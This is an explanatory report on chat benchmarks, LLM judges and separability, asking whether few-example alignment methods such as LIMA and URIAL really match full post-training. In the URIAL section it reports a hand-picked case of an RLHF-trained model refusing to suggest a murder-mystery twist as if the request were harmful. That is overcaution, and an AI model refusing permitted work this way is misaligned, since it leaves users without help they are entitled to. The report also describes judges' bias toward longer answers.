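# Benchmark separability: why easy chat prompt sets cannot distinguish alignment methods

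## Chat benchmarks, LLM judges and the meaning of separability

A chat benchmark is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use chat benchmarks to rank language-model assistants, and in the best-known ones another language model, called the LLM judge, scores the answers. On these benchmarks, researchers have several times found that a cheap way of making an assistant scores about as well as the long training behind commercial chatbots. There are three possible explanations. The cheap methods may really be as good, the prompts may be so easy that a mediocre assistant answers them as well as a good one, or the judge may miss the difference on any prompts. How much these similar scores reveal about the methods depends largely on the benchmark's separability, which is the share of model pairs it can confidently tell apart.

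### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model is a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that when someone asks it a question, it typically repeats the question, produces more questions, or adds background instead of answering. This is unsurprising, since questions on the web often appear in lists of other questions. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into an assistant.

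It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until the model imitates those answers. Imitation is limited because questions of tone, politeness or creativity rarely have one correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that annotators can instead compare several answers from the model, so they don't have to write perfect ones.

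Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account. The researchers worked with OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and a team of 40 contractors. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts so that its answers had a higher predicted reward.

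Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data, pairs of better and worse answers, but trains the assistant on them without a separate reward model. It still needs a frozen reference copy of the model. *Value Drifts* (2025) notes that SimPO, a later variant, removes the reference copy too. Recent recipes typically apply these methods in sequence. *WildTrace* (2026), for example, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Some recipes replace the learned reward with a fixed rule, such as a check of a mathematical answer. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which chat benchmarks try to measure and which no automatic check can score.

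In-context alignment does not change the model's weights. Lin and colleagues place a system prompt (general instructions) and three fixed example exchanges before the user's question, and the base model answers in the same style. They wrote the example answers carefully, so that each one affirms the question, goes through its points in detail and closes with a summary. Another method is SFT on about a thousand examples. This report classes both as alignment methods that need few resources.

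Using prompt examples instead of post-training appeals to developers partly because it saves money. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of annotating 1,000 outputs with language models at $6, a fiftieth of the human price, which implies about $300 for human annotation. Training the reward model and running the reinforcement learning cost extra. The comparison also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches style and format. If three examples in a prompt work as well as full post-training, that supports the hypothesis. But if the benchmark merely failed to show a difference, a developer who skips post-training may unknowingly release a worse assistant.

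Ouyang and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison with human judges. Their contractors preferred the largest fully trained model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time, so the examples closed only some of the gap. Later studies that found parity used stronger base models and better-written examples, but they also used different prompts and, often, a machine judge.

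### How an LLM judge scores an answer

Chat answers are hard to grade with code because a request such as writing a travel blog has no single right answer. Human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) therefore tested whether a strong language model could do the grading. On MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

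In one format, called rating, the judge reads a question and one answer, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. The instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but don't specify how to weigh them. Rating takes little computation because the judge reads each answer only once. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two models, and that scores are likely to shift with a different judge.

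In the other format, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs), so evaluators usually compare each model only with a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

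Both formats separate models poorly at the ends of their scales. Good and very good models receive almost the same score when ratings are near 10 (a ceiling effect), and weak and very weak models all lose nearly every comparison against a much stronger baseline (a floor effect).

### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. GPT-4 rates each turn, and a model's score is the average of the 160 ratings.

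In one writing question, the model must write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it in the second turn so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In a mathematics question, it must find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0 and 2 is the only real solution, a correct answer to the first turn also gives the answer to the second. The set was nonetheless meant to be challenging, and by the standards of 2023 it did spread models out: the base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B (the same model after SFT on user conversations) scored 6.39, and GPT-4 scored 8.99, already within about a point of the maximum.

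Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that models with nearly equal MT-Bench scores can differ widely on a test of knowledge. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on a selection of 3,000 conversations and another on the full collection, which had roughly 77 times as much text. The models scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers concluded that a small, good dataset quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly but does little to improve its MMLU score.

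### AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, the judge chooses between two responses. Its 805 single-turn instructions come from AlpacaFarm, which drew them from five existing test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 156 from Koala and 80 from Vicuna. AlpacaFarm chose this mixture to resemble what people typed into the public demo of the Alpaca model, and describes the instructions as "simple yet realistic". Typical ones are "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" and "What are some toys I can buy my kids for imaginative play?"

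*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 6% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts involve coding and 3% mathematics, or roughly 48 and 24 prompts. More than 20 ask for recipes, and one is "What is the capital of Australia?" The average instruction is 165 characters long, against 202 for an MT-Bench question. WildBench is a competing benchmark, built like Arena-Hard from more demanding user queries, so its creators had an interest in making AlpacaEval look easy, but AlpacaFarm's own description of the set also suggests that it is easy. Coding and mathematics make up a quarter of MT-Bench's questions, so MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are easy in somewhat different ways.

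AlpacaFarm used an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, as the baseline. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer beats the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

The judge's liking for longer answers distorted this number badly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo in one run to be concise and in another to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%, with no change in the model. Their remedy is a regression on the judge's past verdicts:

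P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the model's overall quality, and the instruction term represents how it fares as prompts get harder for the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and levels off for large differences. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted equation and recomputing the win rate gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. Length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

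This length correction matters for claims that lightweight alignment methods match full ones, because the two may produce answers of different lengths, and an unadjusted win rate can favor whichever writes more. The models that dropped the most places under length control were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some of them had benefited from the bias toward longer answers.

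### Chatbot Arena as the reference ranking

Researchers usually check whether a benchmark ranks models sensibly by comparing its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the site in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million a year or so later.

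Chiang and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength ξ such that

P(model A beats model B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. The strengths have confidence intervals, so parts of the reference ranking are themselves uncertain.

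Arena asks users for comparisons because strangers are unlikely to share one grading scale, and later evidence supports that decision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. Arena is therefore a better guide to which of two models people prefer than to whether either model is good.

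Chatbot Arena still only records preferences. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* treats it as a "silver standard" and acknowledges that internet users may look at the surface of an answer and miss its errors.

### Separability and agreement with confidence

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of noisy judgments, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Arena-Hard, proposes measuring how well a benchmark distinguishes models by its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

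The intervals come from bootstrapping. Suppose a model has 160 ratings on MT-Bench. A program draws 160 ratings at random from that pool, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then averages them. Li and colleagues repeat this 100 times for each benchmark. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages, and its width shows how much the score depends on which judgments happened to be in the pool.

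Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, score 8.0, 8.2 and 9.0, each plus or minus 0.3. A's interval runs from 7.7 to 8.3 and B's from 7.9 to 8.5, so they overlap. C's interval starts at 8.7, above both of the others. The benchmark separates two of the three pairs, so its separability is 67%.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not establish that a lightweight alignment method performs about as well as full post-training. The intervals would overlap if the methods were equally good, but also if full post-training were clearly better and the benchmark were too insensitive to show it. When a benchmark separates few pairs of models, researchers should expect most comparisons between reasonable models to show parity.

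High separability does not guarantee a correct ranking. It measures how confidently a benchmark ranks models, and resampling cannot reveal an error that all the judgments share. If the judge always favours long answers, the confidence intervals will still narrow around biased scores. Arena warns against a "confidently incorrect" benchmark in the blog post that introduced Arena-Hard.

For this reason, Li and colleagues add a second measure, agreement with confidence, which compares the benchmark with a reference ranking such as Chatbot Arena's. A pair of models counts +1 if both rankings separate it and place the same model higher, −1 if both separate it but in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate it. The score is the average over all pairs. The table applies this measure to the invented models, using two imaginary references that each separate every pair.

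| Pair | Separated by the benchmark? | Reference ranks C, B, A | Reference ranks B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | yes | +1 | −1 |
| B and C | yes | +1 | −1 |
| Overall | 67% | +0.67 | −0.67 |

Separability is the same whichever reference is right, but agreement changes from clearly positive to clearly negative. An ordinary rank correlation would miss part of this because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores their uncertainty.

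Arena's blog post defines agreement a little differently from the later paper, counting only the pairs that the reference can separate. If the reference could not separate A from B but ranked C above both, the blog's rule would drop the pair of A and B and give an agreement of 1, while the paper's rule would count that pair as zero and give 0.67. Agreement figures from the two are not directly comparable.

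## The view that cheap alignment really matches full post-training

Researchers who take the reported parity at face value start from the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) introduced this hypothesis, under which alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has learned to continue many kinds of text, including patient answers to questions. On this account, it can already write the answer a user wants, and post-training only makes it choose that kind of text.

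Zhou and colleagues reason that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a good base model into a good assistant. Failure in their test of this prediction would have counted heavily against the hypothesis. Success is weaker evidence for it, because it could also mean that the test prompts asked for little beyond style.

### LIMA: a thousand examples

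LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA after SFT on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of the pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person, very short or very long. In their own answers, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

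The test set has 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit's AskReddit forum and 230 written by a group of the researchers, who drew on their own interests and those of friends. This group was meant to work separately from the researchers who wrote training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the two, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than a stranger's would. Crowd workers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another assistant and chose the better one or declared neither significantly better.

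Zhou and colleagues found LIMA's answer at least as good as that of Davinci003, OpenAI's RLHF-trained model, on 65% of prompts. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Bard won only 42% of its comparisons with LIMA, yet the paper still ranked Bard ahead overall. LIMA beat Davinci003 and lost to the other three models by margins that many people in 2023 found surprisingly small.

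LIMA's result does not depend on a machine judge, since crowd workers and GPT-4, given the same instructions, produced largely the same pattern of preferences. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. It agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, while the crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time (with half credit where only one of the two judges declared a tie).

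This view depends on comparisons between different base models. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA against five assistants, and only Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model. It was trained further with SFT on 52,000 machine-generated examples. LIMA beat Alpaca, which suggests that a few careful examples can work better than many careless ones. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LLaMA 65B, so their results can't show how much RLHF would have added.

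Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further. If post-training taught skills, more examples should have helped at least a little. One would expect a plateau if the model were only learning a style of answering. However, a grader that responded mainly to style would produce the same plateau, and Zhou and colleagues used no test of knowledge or reasoning alongside it.

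The LIMA dialogue experiment is harder to dismiss. None of the 1,000 training examples contained a conversation, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of turns they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to keep track of a conversation, so the base model probably had most of that ability already. However, ten conversations is a small sample, and the researchers graded them themselves.

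### URIAL: three examples and no training

LIMA still required changing a model's weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, whose in-context alignment method appeared in the previous section, thought LIMA supported the hypothesis indirectly, and they first looked for more direct evidence in the models' choice of words.

The researchers had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the same question and the answer up to that point, then checked where the tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. With Llama-2-7B and its RLHF-trained version, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. In one answer about the creators of Superman, the tuned model called them "comic book artists" where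 the base model ranked "writers" higher, though either word would fit.

Across three pairs of models, only about 5% to 8% of the aligned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. Many of these were words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which open an answer, change its direction or refuse a request. The two models mostly agreed on names, dates and other facts. They disagreed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the knowledge and needs only a suitable beginning.

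The measurement favors the base model because at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model has written, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. The measurement also gives every unexpected token equal weight. One unexpected token in thirteen may change only the tone of a travel recommendation, but in a calculation a single token can determine whether the rest is right.

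Lin and colleagues' in-context method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), makes the base model write the whole answer itself. Its fixed text runs to 1,011 tokens:

1. A system text explains that a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant follows. It describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, asks for well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone, and allows refusals on controversial topics.
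2. The first example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer declines, sympathises and suggests talking to someone or going to the police.
3. The second asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The answer greets the user, lists six techniques with a short explanation of each and closes with a reminder about the law.
4. The third asks for common types of renewable energy, and the answer goes through five of them in the same format.

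The style of the examples strongly affects the score. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 out of 5 with plainly written examples, 3.72 with examples retrieved for their similarity to each question, and 4.33 with URIAL's three fixed examples. A different set of three, tested on another base model, Mistral-7B, gave almost exactly the same score as the first, so the result does not depend on one particular set.

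### URIAL's test prompts and scores

Lin and colleagues assembled a test set called just-eval-instruct from existing collections. Of its 1,000 prompts, about 420 come from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA's test set and 80 from MT-Bench. The remaining 200 are harmful requests that test safety. GPT-4 rated answers to the first 800 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to the other 200. The overall score is the average of the six aspects.

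Few of the 800 ordinary prompts look demanding. MT-Bench contributes ten questions each in coding, mathematics and reasoning. If the AlpacaEval portion kept the full set's proportions (about 6% coding and 3% mathematics, by WildBench's count), it adds roughly 38 coding and mathematics prompts. That makes about 70 prompts, or 9%, before counting any in LIMA's set, which leans towards advice and general questions. This is an estimate, and some coding and mathematics prompts can be easy.

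| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's or official tuned version | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | RLHF |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | SFT |
| Llama-2-70B (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | RLHF |

Unlike LIMA's comparison, this one holds the base model fixed. URIAL scored higher on the two stronger base models, and Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed when pretraining is good. On Llama-2-7B it scored lower, but almost entirely because of safety, where it got 4.29 against 5.00. Its helpfulness score was higher, at 4.22 against 4.10. The best-known result, 4.63 against 4.44 on Mistral-7B, compares URIAL with SFT alone. Only the two Llama rows compare it with RLHF, and URIAL scored higher in one and lower in the other.

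URIAL's system text includes instructions to write structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, and the judge scores those qualities in three of its six aspects. That alone does not account for the scores, because with Mistral-7B, URIAL also led on helpfulness (4.57 to 4.36) and factuality (4.50 to 4.29). Good presentation may have raised those ratings too, since the same judge gave them after reading the same answers.

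Human annotators also compared pairs of answers on a random sample of 100 prompts. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL on 20.0%, preferred the official version on 8.9% and called 71.1% a tie. For Llama-2-70B the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. If two methods were equally good, a split this uneven, about 20 wins to 9, would still occur roughly one time in fifteen, so the sample is too small to establish that URIAL is better. But the claim is only that URIAL matches full post-training, and annotators saw no difference worth reporting on most of these prompts.

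Post-training can also damage a model, so the view's supporters have reason to expect that a lighter method might sometimes win. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the official tuned version answered that it had not changed. The RLHF-trained Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, treating the request as harmful. These cases are hand-picked, but Lin and colleagues also cite earlier measurements in which one kind of SFT lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 42.5 to 30.3.

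### The argument from ordinary use

A defender of cheap alignment can argue that parity matters even if most of these prompts are easy, because people do ask assistants for recipes, letters, advice and explanations. Zhou and colleagues chose training examples to approximate real user prompts, and AlpacaEval's instructions also imitate real requests. If most requests are of this kind, a method that handles them as well as full post-training gives most users what they need, even if it does worse on competition mathematics.

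The argument is that an advantage on hard requests should be weighted by how common those requests are. Suppose nine requests in ten are ordinary, both methods handle those equally well, and full post-training succeeds 30 percentage points more often on the rest. Its average advantage over all requests is then 3 points. A developer with a small budget could reasonably decide that 3 points don't justify paying for a reward model and a team of annotators. A benchmark full of hard prompts would show a 30-point gap, which would mislead that developer about the overall benefit.

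Parity on ordinary requests would matter, but the evidence for it comes from the evaluations already described, and these found some failures even in ordinary use. LIMA failed to meet the requirements of 6 of the 50 test prompts that Zhou and colleagues examined closely. Before they added dialogue examples, it also lost track of 6 of 10 conversations within three exchanges. They say it is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak answer.

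The average also gives every request equal weight. A slightly dull recipe does a user little harm, but a subtly wrong program may waste a day, so the rare hard requests can account for much of an assistant's value. The argument from ordinary use for cheap alignment therefore depends on who the users are, and is strong for a household assistant but hardly applies to a programming assistant.

### What the view predicts for hard prompts

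If pretraining supplies the abilities, a model that fails a hard problem should fail because its base model cannot solve it. Two assistants built from one base model should therefore fail on much the same problems, however their developers aligned them, and a better base model should help both. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of post-training can draw out an ability that the model never acquired in pretraining. It applies this even to reasoning, arguing that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples only teaches a model to lay out reasoning it could already do.

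URIAL's scores are consistent with the prediction. Moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B raised URIAL's score by 0.41, while replacing URIAL with a tuned version of the same base model changed the score by at most 0.19 in either direction. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models, both tuned and untuned, were weaker than OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and scientific topics and about equal to them elsewhere, which looks like a difference between base models. Even so, they advise against replacing SFT or RLHF with URIAL everywhere, and say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

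This caution exposes a gap in the argument. Even if post-training cannot add any ability that the base model lacks, three examples might draw out only half of the abilities it has. To match full post-training on hard prompts, a method that uses few examples must draw out as much ability as full post-training does. Later retests of URIAL and of LIMA-style tuning examine whether these methods do so.

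### How the hypothesis has changed since 2025

The LIMA and URIAL experiments are from 2023, and their models are long outdated. People still defend the hypothesis, though they now tend to claim something different.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) stays close to the original. It argues that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", are enough to push a base model into the narrower range of continuations typical of tuned models. In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter base model answered the prompts in URIAL's test set, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. The experiment concerns how predictable the text becomes. It helps explain why a short prompt changes a model's manner so much, but it offers little evidence on whether the answers to hard questions are right.

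Others accept that post-training draws on what pretraining supplied but reject the word "superficial". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training does far more than adjust style, and it raises scores on a range of reasoning tests. The elicitation theory attributes those gains to bringing out abilities the base model already had. It keeps the claim that abilities come from pretraining but gives no reason to expect that bringing them out takes little training.

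*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial, which it defines as whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its final layer, the one that converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. Retraining that layer reproduced the tuned model's safety, but a gap between the two models remained on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

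The most thorough defence comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They think that supporters and critics have talked past each other because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and they replace both with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when given θ.

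The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of additional weights, all compressed, so URIAL, LIMA and other methods can be compared in bits. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a program the size of a single image file raised it to 78.4%. These answers can be checked without an LLM judge, so the results show that a very small intervention can release a good deal of mathematical ability. However, a program's length doesn't include the work of finding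 it, so a short program may still take a lot of work to produce.

Critics had objected that performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning, whereas a superficial process should level off quickly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a high target score may need a longer program, and that the hypothesis should state the target. They also found that retraining only the final layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, which weakens the argument that the gap on mathematics reflects something deep. Their version of the hypothesis is more precise than the original but harder to refute, because they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial.

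It also drops the claim that cheap alignment matches full post-training. In their experiments, prompts such as URIAL's produced the best results only at the shortest program lengths, and the gains were modest. When the program could be longer, training on examples or adding weights did better. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score they reached was 58.4% starting from the pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the fully post-trained one. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model has followed instructions, the scores were 49.6% and 70.5%. The post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which may account for part of the difference.

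## The view that easy prompts create the parity

The second explanation of the parity is that lightweight and full alignment methods score alike on chat benchmarks because the prompts are too easy. If every competent assistant answers a prompt well, comparing the answers can't show which assistant is better. A request for a list of children's toys, for example, is much harder to get wrong than a prompt from GSM8K or IFEval, where post-training gave SmolLM3 a clear lead.

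The case for this view comes mainly from researchers who built harder prompt sets, namely Li and colleagues (Arena-Hard) and Lin and colleagues (WildBench). Five of WildBench's nine creators, including the lead author, had also worked on the in-context alignment method URIAL, so they are unlikely to have set out to discredit that approach.

"Hello" is the extreme case of an easy prompt. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) report in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that first-time visitors type greetings so often that thinning out the most common prompts removed about 8.6% of the site's votes. A vote between two replies to "hello" shows little more than which greeting the visitor liked.

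Easy prompts can also hide a difference that harder ones would show. Suppose a benchmark has 805 prompts, as AlpacaEval does, but only 80 are hard enough to separate a fully post-trained model from a lightly aligned one. The fully post-trained model wins 70% of the time on those 80. On the other 725, both answers are fine and the judge picks between them at random. The overall win rate is then about 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 48.5% to 55.5%, so the two models look equal. The 80 hard prompts alone would have given a win rate of 70%, with an interval from 60% to 80%, which is entirely above 50%. A judge that reliably declared ties on the easy prompts would avoid most of this noise, but judges often find some reason to choose, such as length, and even WildBench's instructions are to use ties sparingly.

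Prompts that every assistant fails are as uninformative as easy ones. The useful prompts are those that only some of the assistants being compared can handle, and the set of such prompts changes as models improve.

### How BenchBuilder chooses Arena-Hard's prompts

Expert-written questions are expensive. GPQA, a set of about 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, cost more than $120,000. Li and colleagues wanted hard prompts for much less, so they built BenchBuilder, a pipeline that searches for them among prompts people have already typed. Running it on 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena cost about $500. It works in five steps:

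1. It removes duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and prompts that are not in English.
2. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. This gives about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo checks each prompt for seven qualities and gives one point for each, so every prompt has a quality score from 0 to 7.
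4. The pipeline discards prompts that score below 6 and topics whose average is below 5. More than 500 topics remain.
5. It picks 250 of those topics at random and takes two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

The topic cut-off is 6 in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the blog post that introduced Arena-Hard, and 5 in the later paper.

The table lists the seven qualities. The shares come from a separate run in which GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts.

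| Quality | What the prompt must do | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | ask for a well-defined output | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | test knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Complexity | have several components or levels | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | require analysis, beyond reciting facts | 34.9% |
| Creativity | need an inventive approach | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | need a precise and correct answer | 39.0% |
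| Real-world application | relate to practical use | 87.9% |

In that run, 17.9% of prompts scored 6 or more and only 0.2% had all seven qualities, so nearly every prompt that passes the cut-off lacks exactly one. In most cases the missing quality is presumably creativity, the rarest, since few requests call for both invention and technical precision. This makes it hard for fiction prompts to pass. In examples from Li, Chiang and Dunlap, a request for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America has three of the qualities, while a request for a home-made hydroponic nutrient solution with precise amounts has six.

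The score is a rough measure of difficulty. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" gets four points because it is specific, is practical, belongs to a definite field and has one correct answer. A request to integrate exp(−x²) over the real line, step by step, gets six, although the answer (√π) is a standard textbook result that a model may have memorised.

To score a model on the 500 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo compares its answers with those of GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates the two answers on a five-point scale, from one being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. A Bradley–Terry model, like the one behind Chatbot Arena's ranking, turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate, which a heavy loss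 lowers more than a narrow one.

### Testing the quality score

Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 well-known models and MT-Bench only 22.6%, but the two benchmarks differ in much besides difficulty. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the quality score on its own. They drew 50 prompts at random for each score from 0 to 7 and had GPT-4-Turbo compare three pairs of models on them:

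- GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat
- Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku
- Mistral Large and the smaller Mixtral 8x7B

They then grouped the scores into bands of two and calculated a win rate and a confidence interval for each band. In all three pairs, the gap between the two models' win rates widened as the quality score rose.

Each band had about the same number of prompts, so the wider gaps can't come from a larger sample. The quality score depends only on the text of the prompt, so the prompts weren't chosen by which model won on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a near-tie on low-scoring prompts gives little reason to think two models are equally good.

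This result is weaker evidence about alignment methods, because the models in each pair differ in far more than their post-training. Someone who believes that abilities come from pretraining would also expect hard prompts to favour the better base model. To distinguish the two views, a test would need to align the same base model both minimally and fully, then compare the two assistants at each quality score. Li and colleagues compared only developers' own chat models, none of which was aligned in context.

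### How WildBench chooses and scores its tasks

WildBench draws on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns, and queries that were very short or very long. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user's interests would dominate.

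GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated every remaining task on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". Lin and colleagues excluded a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, with roughly the same mix of categories as WildChat, and human reviewers removed those that made no sense. The current version has 1,024 tasks. This difficulty filter is more lenient than Arena-Hard's, which excludes about four prompts in five, because a single medium rating is enough to keep a task.

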